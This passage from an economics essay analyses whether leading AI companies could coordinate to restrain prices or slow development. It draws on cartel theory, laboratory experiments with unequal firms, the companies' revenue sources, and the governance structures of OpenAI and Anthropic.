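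In the earlier example, two firms can serve 80 and 40 customers, and demand varies evenly between 90 and 102. If customers will pay at most 1, Garrod and Olczak's formulas imply that the firms would together earn an average of 84 per period by competing, 88 by colluding tacitly (if they were patient enough) and 96 by forming a cartel, before any fines. The cartel is worth 8 per period more than tacit collusion. If the authorities have a 10% chance of catching it in each period, they convict it once every ten periods on average, so the firms earn more from it than from tacit collusion as long as the total fine is below 80. The cartel also requires less patience. With a total fine of 40, its critical discount factor is 0.78, compared with 0.89 for tacit collusion.

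Two firms that could each serve 60 customers would gain nothing from forming a cartel. Each can tell immediately when the other has cheated, so they already earn 96 by colluding tacitly, and any fine would deter them from meeting.

Only some differences between firms make a cartel more attractive. A very small firm's price cuts are hard to spot, but a cartel can make up for this by sharing sales figures. Sharing figures doesn't help with a very large firm, which has less reason to stick to an agreement because it has little to fear from ordinary competition. In Garrod and Olczak's model, the larger the biggest firm is, the harder both tacit collusion and cartels are to sustain.

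Differences between AI companies may therefore push them from silent restraint towards explicit talks, unless one company is so far ahead that it would rather compete. This has advantages for the public when the restraint is on prices, because talks leave evidence and a member of a cartel can often escape a fine by being the first to report it. But by the same reasoning, companies this different would probably have to talk to slow development together, and could not rely on each following the others.

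### Experiments without communication

In a laboratory, researchers can give players different costs and compare their behavior to the competitive outcome, which nobody can observe directly in a real industry. In most of the experiments, two players act as rival firms and are paid according to their profits.

Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, ran one of the first experiments of this kind. In 19 pairs both players had low costs, in 21 both had high costs, and in 25 one had low costs and the other high. The players chose how much to produce for at least 35 periods and could not communicate. The pairs with unequal costs cooperated less and took longer to reach steady production levels.

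Mason later reanalysed the choices of the low-cost pairs and the unequal pairs. The table shows Mason's estimates of the output players eventually settled on, compared with the competitive level. Lower output raises the price, so it indicates more collusion.

| Player | Competitive output | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of an equal, low-cost pair | 32 | 29.2 |
| Low-cost member of an unequal pair | 36 | 33.2 |
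| High-cost member of an unequal pair | 24 | 24.5 |

Members of the equal pairs cut their output by almost three units, about a third of the cut that would have maximised their joint profit. The low-cost players in the unequal pairs cut theirs by the same amount, but their high-cost partners did not cut at all. Mason concludes that the small firm spoils the cooperation, as small producers did in OPEC and Texas. The estimate for the high-cost players has a standard error of 4.3 units, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. Many of them may have cut their output while many others raised it.

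Mason suggests that high-cost players might hold out because they dislike earning less than their partners or because they are less patient. Not knowing what the other player stands to gain seems to matter less. In *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, Mason and Phillips (1997) let some pairs see each other's profits. This helped pairs with equal costs to cooperate but made no difference to the total output of pairs with unequal costs. If dissimilar AI companies disagree about who should give up more, publishing their accounts may not help them agree.

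Fonseca and Normann (2008) ran an experiment in which players acted as two or three firms with limited capacity and set prices, with total capacity held constant. Davies and Olczak report that prices were lower when the firms were unequal, whether there were two or three, but that adding a third firm lowered prices more than inequality did. Huck, Normann and Oechssler pooled 19 studies of equal firms and found that, on average, only pairs held output below the competitive level. The leading AI companies face both obstacles to tacit collusion, since they differ from one another and there are more than two of them.

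### Experiments with communication

In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016), Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal tested whether communication lets unequal sellers collude as easily as equal ones. The participants were 242 students at Chapman University in California, who formed 73 pairs, 16 groups of three and 12 groups of four. Each session lasted at least 40 periods. In the equal pairs, each player could make 12 units at low cost, while in the unequal pairs one could make 18 and the other 6. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the most profitable common price was 102.

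Some pairs could not communicate, some could announce a non-binding price before each period, and some could chat in writing for a minute. Each group had 12 or 13 pairs. The table gives the results for periods 21 to 40, after the players had time to learn.

| Communication | Average price, equal pairs | Average price, unequal pairs | Periods out of 20 with the same high price, equal pairs | The same, unequal pairs |
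|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 63.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Price announcements | 79.5 | 70.6 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Written chat | 98.9 | 99.5 | 18.3 | 11.0 |

Without communication, equal pairs charged about 10% more than unequal ones, but this gap is uncertain. In a simple comparison of the pairs, a difference this large would appear about one time in eight even if costs had no effect, although the gap is statistically significant in a regression on the prices in each period.

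Chat had a much clearer effect. It raised the average price by about 29 in equal pairs and 37 in unequal pairs, which closed the gap between the two groups. It also let unequal pairs agree on arrangements that would have been hard to reach without it. In one pair, the players took turns selling at 102 while the other stayed out of the market. In another, the low-cost player charged 90, while the high-cost player charged 82 and limited sales so that both earned the same.

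Announcements worked less well for unequal pairs. Their prices rose, but they seldom settled on a common price or a stable profit. Harrington and colleagues think this is because equal players only need to agree on a price, while unequal players may also want to agree on how much each will sell, which they could not announce. Promising to match a rival's price is another common way to keep prices up without talks. According to a Purdue University thesis, *Essays on pricing in experimental duopoly markets*, such promises raised prices significantly when costs were equal, but when costs were unequal the effect depended on the size of the difference.

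Groups of four also charged much more with chat, an average of 93.4 against 59.2 with announcements alone. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) compared markets of two, four and six firms and found that pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when firms could not communicate, but that the number of firms made no significant difference when they could exchange written messages. Both experiments fit Garrod and Olczak's explanation, because communication adds most where tacit collusion is hardest.

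Real managers may need less explicit communication to coordinate than the students in Harrington and colleagues' experiment did, because managers may have dealt with the same rivals for years, whereas the students met for two hours. Harrington and colleagues mention that airlines, which differ from one another far more than the students did in the experiment, appear to have coordinated by announcing future fares.

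### Dividing the gains

Firms that agree to collude do not necessarily benefit equally. In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, Fischer and Normann (2019) studied pairs of players with unequal costs who chose how much to produce. Pairs who could not communicate failed to cooperate and produced roughly the competitive amounts. Fischer's thesis, *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, includes an earlier version of the study and reports that joint profits rose when players could talk, but nearly all of the gain went to the high-cost player.

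A numerical example shows why such pairs find it hard to agree. Suppose that the price is 91 minus total output and that one firm makes each unit for 13 and the other for 25. If they compete, they earn 900 and 324. Their joint profit is highest, at 1,521, if the high-cost firm closes, but it has no reason to do so without a side payment. If they split profits equally without side payments, each could earn at most about 630, so the low-cost firm would do better by competing. If they raised both profits in the same proportion, they could earn about 1,005 and 362, a gain of 12% each. However, the high-cost firm would have to cut its output by about a third, while the low-cost firm would cut its output by only about a fifth, and the high-cost firm may object to earning so much less than its rival.

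The costs in this example come from *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025), in which simple computer programs that learn by trial and error replaced the people. The programs could not communicate, yet they reached profitable arrangements at every level of cost difference. Of the rules Martin and colleagues considered, equal proportional gains described the division best. They conclude that similar firms may no longer be more prone to collusion than dissimilar ones once algorithms make the decisions.

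That conclusion depends partly on the measure used. As costs diverged in the simulations, the output that maximises joint profit rose from 36 to 45 while the competitive output stayed at 48, so very unequal firms could maximise joint profit with a smaller cut in output. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that differences between firms will always protect customers. It also suggests that some of the difficulty in the human experiments comes from how people feel about an unequal division, since the programs were designed only to pursue their own profits.

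Another of Fischer's results supports this. When players had to win the low-cost role in a contest, the low-cost player earned more, and pairs often colluded by producing equal amounts. The role carried the same cost advantage with or without the contest, but winning it may have changed what both players thought they deserved.

### Players who want the same thing

These beliefs about fairness are the closest the experiments come to differences in aims. Otherwise the researchers varied costs, capacity and the number of firms, and paid every player according to profit. In the experiment by Harrington and colleagues, both members of an unequal pair even preferred the same common price, 102. They had to find a way to reach it and perhaps argue about how to divide the gains, but neither thought a high price was a bad idea.

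The real-world evidence has a similar gap. Davies and Olczak had to use market shares to measure how much firms differed, but two companies with equal shares may have different owners, sources of income and plans. Cartel members had also already decided that they wanted higher prices. Unlike a high-cost producer holding out for a larger quota, a company that believes a slowdown in AI would be dangerous would still object if it were offered a larger share of the gains.

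## How a company's source of revenue shapes the restraint it wants

The players in those experiments all earned their money from the price of what they sold, but AI companies earn theirs in different ways. Some chatbot users pay a monthly subscription, some see advertisements instead of paying, and some use the chatbot at work while their employer pays for each query. Other companies earn money by selling the chips that chatbots run on. Companies with different sources of revenue want the industry to hold back on different things, and by different amounts.

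### Subscriptions and advertising

Suppose that the number of people who use an AI service is Q = 100 − P, where P is the price, and that each user costs 20 to serve. If companies compete on price, the price falls to 20, so 80 people use the service and no company makes a profit. If the companies instead choose the price that maximises their joint profit, (100 − P)(P − 20), they charge 60, serve 40 users and earn 1,600 between them.

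Now suppose that a company also earns an amount a from advertising for each user. Its profit from the whole market would be (100 − P)(P − 20 + a), which is highest when

P = 60 − a/2.

A company that earns 40 per user from advertising would prefer a price of 40, and one that earns 120 would prefer to charge nothing. The table shows the profit each would make if it served everyone at each of these prices.

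| Price | Users | Subscriptions only | Subscriptions and 40 per user in advertising | Subscriptions and 120 per user in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| 0 | 100 | −2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Each company prefers a different price. Zero is probably the most obvious common price, but the company that relies on subscriptions would lose 20 on every user. The first two companies could meet halfway at 50, but to reach that figure independently, each would need to know what the other earns from advertising. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a common price would be even harder to find with more companies.

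Advertising also makes a price war less of a threat. Against a rival with only subscriptions, the company that earns 40 per user from advertising can charge just under 20, serve all 80 users and make 3,200 per period. If it shared the market equally, it would make 1,600 at a price of 60 and 1,800 at 40, the price it prefers. It would therefore not stick to an equal split, however patient it was. Even at a price of 40, it would need 89% of the users to make as much as in a price war. The company that earns 120 per user would charge nothing with or without a price war, so its rivals could not threaten it with one.

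Even a much smaller advertising business can make an agreement hard to sustain. If advertising brings in 10 per user, the company's critical discount factor for an equal split at a price of 60 is 0.84, compared with 0.50 for its rival. Lowering the common price to 55, which the company would prefer, only reduces its critical discount factor to 0.83. Once advertising brings in more than about 14 per user, an equal split fails at every price.

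The example assumes that users do not mind advertisements, that the models are equally good, that the rival cannot sell advertising too, and that every user costs the same to serve. But an AI agent on a long task may call a model many times while nobody is looking at a screen, and advertising is unlikely to pay for that. The conflict over price should therefore be sharpest for consumer chatbots and weaker for tools that do paid work.

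A company's source of revenue affects whether people whose labour is no longer needed can use its service. At a price of 60, only 40 of the 100 potential users have the service, while at a price of zero everyone does. A company funded by advertising has more reason than a seller of subscriptions to serve people with little money, but advertisers pay to reach people who can buy things. If the advertising income from each user without wages fell from 120 to 40, the company's preferred price for them would rise from 0 to 40, which many of them could not pay.

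### The chip maker's share

Suppose chip prices stay fixed and the chip maker earns a fixed margin on the computing power each user needs. If the AI companies collude instead of competing, the number of users falls from 80 to 40. The companies' joint profit rises from 0 to 1,600, while the chip maker loses half its income. For instance, if chips account for half of the 20 it costs to serve each user, and the chip maker keeps three quarters of the chip price as its margin, its income drops from 600 to 300.

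The fixed chip price is a strong assumption, but relaxing it does not necessarily help the chip maker. In this market, collusion halves the number of users at any given chip price, so a chip maker free to set its price would choose the same one with or without collusion, and collusion would still halve its income. It would do better if it could charge a lump sum or take a share of its customers' revenue, because it could then get part of the 1,600.

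The chip maker could also avoid the loss if chips were so scarce that it sold all it could make with or without restraint. Computing power has recently been in short supply. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. When supply is this short, mild restraint among AI companies might shorten the queue for chips before it reduced the chip maker's sales.

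Chip makers and users both want AI to be cheap and widely used. Their interests may differ over a slowdown in AI development, which would protect the public if it prevented an accident but would reduce demand for chips.

### Where the money comes from

Meta is the closest real example of a company that sells only advertising. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its apps had 3.64 billion daily users in September, so it earned about $17 in advertising per daily user over the quarter. Most of this revenue comes from social media, and Meta might not earn as much from people using an AI model.

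Alphabet, Google's parent company, has more mixed sources of revenue. Its revenue for the same quarter was $127.58 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Advertising on search and related services made up about half. The division that includes search, YouTube, paid subscriptions and devices made up 75%, so advertising's total share was between about half and 75%. Cloud computing revenue, which had doubled in a year, made up 24%.

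Sacra reports that Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. Over the 12 months to September, about 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Rijo (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic's IPO prospectus never mentions advertising.

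Microsoft, which also sells mainly to organisations, has an interest in Anthropic's sales as well as its own, because it runs an online marketplace where businesses buy access to Claude. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies can both charge for the computing power and collect a fee on the sale.

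OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that businesses and consumers each brought in about half of the company's revenue, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, a Chinese news report. Revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion. The company had nearly 100 million paying users, but most of its 1.2 billion weekly users paid nothing. By the end of August, its new advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than $1 per weekly user. On this measure, OpenAI is still much more like the subscription seller in the example than like Meta.

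Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October. Chips and other equipment for data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8%. The company can therefore lose a great deal if customers buy fewer chips, even if every AI company becomes more profitable.

### Prices that are hard to compare

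Companies also charge for different things. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its basic individual subscription and, for its Opus 5.5 model, $4 per million tokens a customer sends and $20 per million tokens the model produces. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions earns more when subscribers use the service less, as long as they keep paying, while one that charges by the token earns more when customers use it more. The first would benefit if all companies tightened their usage limits, while the second would rather they all kept token prices high.

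Even if companies settled on a price per token, customers might still pay less and less for each task. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous Opus model. According to 孙, OpenAI released a model in September that matched its leading one on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task. A rival might see such a release as a price cut, even if the developer considers it ordinary technical progress.

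Anthropic and OpenAI have recently shown little sign of restraint in price competition. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its total revenue rose by 47%. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% over the same period, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes partly to "aggressive price cuts". Demand was growing so fast that both companies could cut prices and still increase their revenue. These cuts are consistent with ordinary competition, but do not show how the companies would behave if growth slowed.

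### Why a company may give a model away

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company may give away the first product to sell more of the second. This is one reason a company might publish an open-weight model.

In the worked market, suppose two companies share the users at a price of 60 and earn 800 each. One of them also has another business that earns k for every person who uses AI, whichever company serves that person. If it publishes an equally good model, anyone can run that model for 20 per user. The price falls to 20, the number of users rises from 40 to 80, and neither company makes a profit on its model. The publisher loses 800 and gains 40 times k, so publishing is profitable when k is above 20. A company that never sold access to its model has no 800 to lose, so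 publishing is profitable whenever k is above zero. In both cases, the company has already paid to train the model.

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023. That July, it made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. The exception covered only a few very large companies, several of them Meta's direct rivals. In a public letter a year later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, as Meta's phone apps depend on Apple.

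The policy has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, and gave safety as the reason. Meta may also have a commercial reason, because the better its models become, the more it could earn by keeping them to itself. In October 2026 Meta described a new model, Muse Wonder, as its first frontier model. However, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report from September, describes Meta as still pursuing its older strategy of expanding an open AI system that other companies and developers can build on.

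Nvidia has an even clearer reason to favour open models, because people need chips to run a model no matter who made it. It publishes some open models itself and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

A rival's open release directly threatens a company that sells access to models. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose maker built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This lets Cursor's maker pay less for computing and keep its customers, while Anthropic loses some of the usage it charges for. An understanding to withhold open-weight models would suit Anthropic much better than it would suit Nvidia, and Meta's view would depend on how good its own models were.

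### The dispute over chip exports to China

Anthropic and Nvidia have argued in public over whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. In spring 2025, Anthropic urged the US government to tighten its export controls. It described smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps or shipped them alongside live lobsters. A spokesperson for Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and said American companies should focus on innovation.

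Each company's position matches its source of revenue. Nvidia sells chips, and China would be one of its largest markets. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips there, so any sales the two governments allowed would add to that figure. Anthropic sells access to models, and Chinese developers compete with it for customers. Having fewer advanced chips would make it harder for those developers to train strong models and serve many users.

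The market in the worked example shows how much these interests can differ. Suppose American AI companies share the market at a price of 60, and a Chinese developer with enough chips would bring the price back down to 20. Selling it the chips would double the chip maker's income and eliminate the AI companies' profit of 1,600. American AI companies are not known to be colluding, but a strong new competitor would reduce their profits even without collusion.

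But the companies may hold these views for reasons other than revenue. Anthropic argues that advanced AI would give the Chinese government dangerous military and political power, and in September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that cared only about immediate sales would have kept those customers, but refusing them may also have protected Anthropic's business, since some could have used Claude's answers to train competing models. Nvidia argues that export controls push China to develop its own chips, which may be true even though Nvidia would gain from the policy it recommends.

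This makes an industry-wide understanding on chip exports very unlikely. Nvidia would have to give up sales so that other companies faced less competition, and the model companies could not punish it with a price war because they do not sell chips. They could get chips elsewhere, and Anthropic already leases some that Google designed. But while computing power is scarce, turning away Nvidia would hurt them too.

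### Who gains and who loses

The table applies the same reasoning to four restraints. It shows only the direct effect on revenue, so a company may still support a restraint that would lower its revenue or oppose one that would raise it.

| Restraint | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping prices up | Companies that sell subscriptions or usage, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Users, Nvidia, and companies such as Meta that earn more from advertising when more people use a service |
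| Slowing the pace of development | Companies whose current models already sell well, and the public if safety work catches up | Nvidia, companies that hope to overtake the leaders, and people who would benefit early from better AI |
| Withholding open-weight models | Companies that sell access to closed models | Nvidia, developers who build on open models, and users who want cheap or private AI |
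| Limiting chip sales to China | American companies that compete with Chinese models | Nvidia, Chinese developers, and customers who would buy their models |

Nvidia gains from none of the four. The companies that sell access to models come closest to wanting the same things, but even they may disagree about pace.

If every AI company slows down, a company that sells a good model can save on training, and its current model stays valuable for longer. But if some competitors keep advancing, or open-weight models catch up, it can no longer justify charging more. Fried describes investment in Anthropic as a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper ones improve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as showing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

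Long contracts for computing power make a slowdown riskier. Sacra puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Fried notes that these contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic does not use the capacity, whereas many of its customers pay by usage and have made no long commitment. If a slowdown left customers with less reason to increase their usage, Anthropic would still owe the money. The risk would be smaller if the companies limited only the training of new models, since Anthropic could then use the spare chips to serve customers.

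Nvidia is similarly exposed, because its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. A sudden slowdown could leave it paying for parts nobody wanted. If companies announced a slowdown well in advance, Nvidia and Anthropic could each reduce their costs by signing fewer new contracts before it began.

### Companies with several sources of revenue

One objection to this reasoning is that the largest companies have several sources of revenue. Google sells advertising, but it also has a cloud business, its own chips and a stake in Anthropic, so its interests are not just those of an advertising company.

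Mixing revenue sources can bring companies' preferred prices closer together. If a company in the worked market earned 40 per user in advertising from half its users and nothing from the rest, and charged everyone the same price, it would prefer a price of 50, halfway between the preferred prices of a company that relied on subscriptions and one that earned 40 from every user. Two companies with the same mixture would agree completely. In practice, though, a company can charge different users different prices. OpenAI offers free and paid versions of ChatGPT, and rivals may accept its subscription price but object to how much it gives away.

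Other mixtures of revenue weaken a restraint. Google's cloud business supplies computing power to Anthropic under a commitment of at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra, and Claude competes with Google's own Gemini models on the same cloud platform. Suppose that one of two companies in the worked market similarly hosts the other's model, and earns a margin of 10 on every user of either model. If they share the market at a price of 60, the host earns 1,200 in total. If the restraint collapses, it earns nothing on its own model but still earns 800 from computing for the 80 users. Because the host would lose less from a price war than the company whose model it hosts, its critical discount factor is 0.67, compared with 0.50 without the hosting business.

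Divisions inside a company may also disagree. Google's Gemini team would gain if customers abandoned Claude, while its cloud team would lose business from Anthropic, a very large customer. Managers responsible for advertising may want a free AI service to attract as many people as possible, while those responsible for subscriptions may want to keep its best features for subscribers. A rival that sees Google cut a price cannot easily tell whether the company has stopped supporting a shared restraint or one division has won an internal argument. If the rival responds with a price war, it may be punishing a decision that Google was about to reverse.

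Senior executives can settle such disputes, and they almost certainly would for a decision as large as slowing development. The company's overall profit should then matter more than any one division's. But overall profit may not determine what the company wants either. Meta spent $34.91 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, and it paid out more cash than its business brought in. A joint slowdown would let it spend less while it continued to earn money from advertising. Zuckerberg nevertheless opposed a common pace for the industry that September. He may expect better models to increase Meta's revenue by more than they cost, or he may have reasons that do not appear in the company's accounts.

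## Founding missions and founders' beliefs

OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a stated purpose other than profit, and each has written it into its legal structure. Such a purpose might lead a company to accept a slowdown that cost it money, or to refuse one if its leaders believed the world would be in more danger with anyone else ahead. The outcome depends on who controls the company and what they think AI is for.

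### OpenAI's charter and restructuring

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

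OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first would give that rival less reason to rush. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and rivals cannot enforce the promise, so they cannot count on it when deciding how fast to go. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked it.

Research soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about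 26% of the shares. It will probably get more than it would have under the cap if profits are moderate and less if they are enormous, which is when people without work would most need a share of them.

The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had investigated the change, secured a commitment that the foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

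In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors responsible left the board. Many employees had a financial reason to support him as well as loyalty, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode showed that a board with the legal right to overrule management may be unable to do so if the staff object. It was not a clear choice between safety and profit, because the board had not said it wanted to slow development.

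### Anthropic's trust

All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors may therefore give up profit for the public's benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

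Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect some of the directors. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board.

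The trust soon lost that majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and the seat was still empty in early October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The company's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties, so for about five months the trust could not outvote management even if all its directors agreed.

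The listing gave the founders more power. A company they own together has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Public investors can do little to force Anthropic to slow down or speed up.

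Critics had long suspected that the trust was weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that it could act against shareholders' wishes. The trust does have some powers. According to loops, Anthropic must notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors a chance to object. But there is no public record of the trust removing a director or stopping a decision.

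A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic would keep to a restraint should therefore look mainly at what its founders want, though this may change when they leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have gone, and the board will then split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that.

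### Will a mission-led company give up profit?

Companies with a public mission will find it easier to slow down together only if they are willing to lose money for their mission and do not need that money to pursue it. Their missions must also call for the same restraint.

There is some evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for this reason. One example is its refusal to sell to majority Chinese-owned companies, although that may also have protected its business. In a clearer case, in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the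 military, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic had accepted a loss, but its rival got the contract, which shows that a mission can make one company hold back without making others do so.

Other evidence suggests that competition often outweighs the mission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said both were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). One former employee's judgement is weak evidence about a company's motives, but it fits with Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which describes a report that found companies across the industry weakening their promises.

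Mission-led companies can need money too. Anthropic, for example, needs it for safety research and for the computing power to stay at the frontier. The economist Tomas Philipson and the judge Richard Posner argued more generally in *Antitrust in the Not-for-Profit Sector* (2009) that nonprofits have the same incentive to restrain trade as ordinary firms, because they too can use the extra profit for whatever they care about.

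The worked market from the previous section shows when this holds. The number of users is 100 − P, each costs 20 to serve, and two companies share them equally. A company that spends all its profit on safety research wants a price of 60, exactly like one that pays its profit to shareholders. Now suppose that a company instead values each person who uses AI at w, no matter which company serves them. It values a common price of P at

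(100 − P)(P − 20)/2 + w(100 − P),

which is highest when P = 60 − w. If w is 20, the company still wants to hold the price at 40, twice the cost. If w is 40, it prefers 20, the price under ordinary competition, and gains nothing from colluding. So a mission protects customers only if it includes giving people access, and only if the company cares enough about access compared with money.

### What nonprofits have done

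Hospitals provide the best evidence on prices, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals often serve the same area. The economist William Lynk studied California hospitals in 1995 and found that greater market power was associated with lower prices at nonprofits and higher prices at for-profits. A year later, two nonprofit hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, used this research to defend their merger and promised to freeze their prices. The judge let them merge although they would dominate the city.

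Later studies mostly contradicted Lynk. David Dranove and Richard Ludwick reanalysed the data in 1999 and found that the result depended on how Lynk had measured prices and competition. With what they considered better measures, nonprofits also charged more when they had more market power. Emmett Keeler and colleagues found the same in California, with an effect that grew between 1986 and 1994. Michael Vita and Seth Sacher found that prices rose substantially after a nonprofit hospital in Santa Cruz bought its main competitor. In these studies, a public mission did not reliably keep hospital prices down, though we can infer little about AI from the size of these effects, because hospitals are local and insurers pay most of their bills.

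Nonprofits have also jointly limited competition for a purpose they considered charitable. From the late 1950s, the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, rather than use merit scholarships to compete for the best students. Their officials met each spring to review the students admitted by more than one of the schools and set how much each family should pay.

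The universities performed all three tasks a restraint requires. Need was an obvious principle to agree on. The annual meetings made deviations easy to detect, and each university expected the others to retaliate if it broke the agreement. In 1986, Princeton began giving undergraduates $1,000 merit-based research grants, but it ended the programme after the others complained.

The US government sued in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled, while MIT argued in *United States v. Brown University* that the policy was charity and so outside antitrust law. An appeals court disagreed in 1993, because financial aid is a discount on the price of education and the universities benefited from the students the aid attracted. But the court ruled that the trial judge should have properly considered MIT's argument that the policy helped poorer students attend. MIT and the government then settled on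 terms that allowed much of the policy to continue, though not the comparison of individual awards.

Economists still disagree about who gained. Dennis Carlton, who was MIT's expert witness, and his colleagues later found no evidence that the agreement had raised the average amount students paid. But it hurt strong students from richer families, who might otherwise have received merit scholarships. The universities may have sincerely wanted to help poor students and also been glad to avoid a costly competition for talented ones.

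This is the most encouraging example for AI companies that want to slow down together, but the universities were much more alike than the companies are. They had similar status and sources of income, believed in the same policy, and did not think education would become dangerous if another university pulled ahead. They also met every year, which supports Garrod and Olczak's argument that explicit talks matter.

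### Similar missions, different policies

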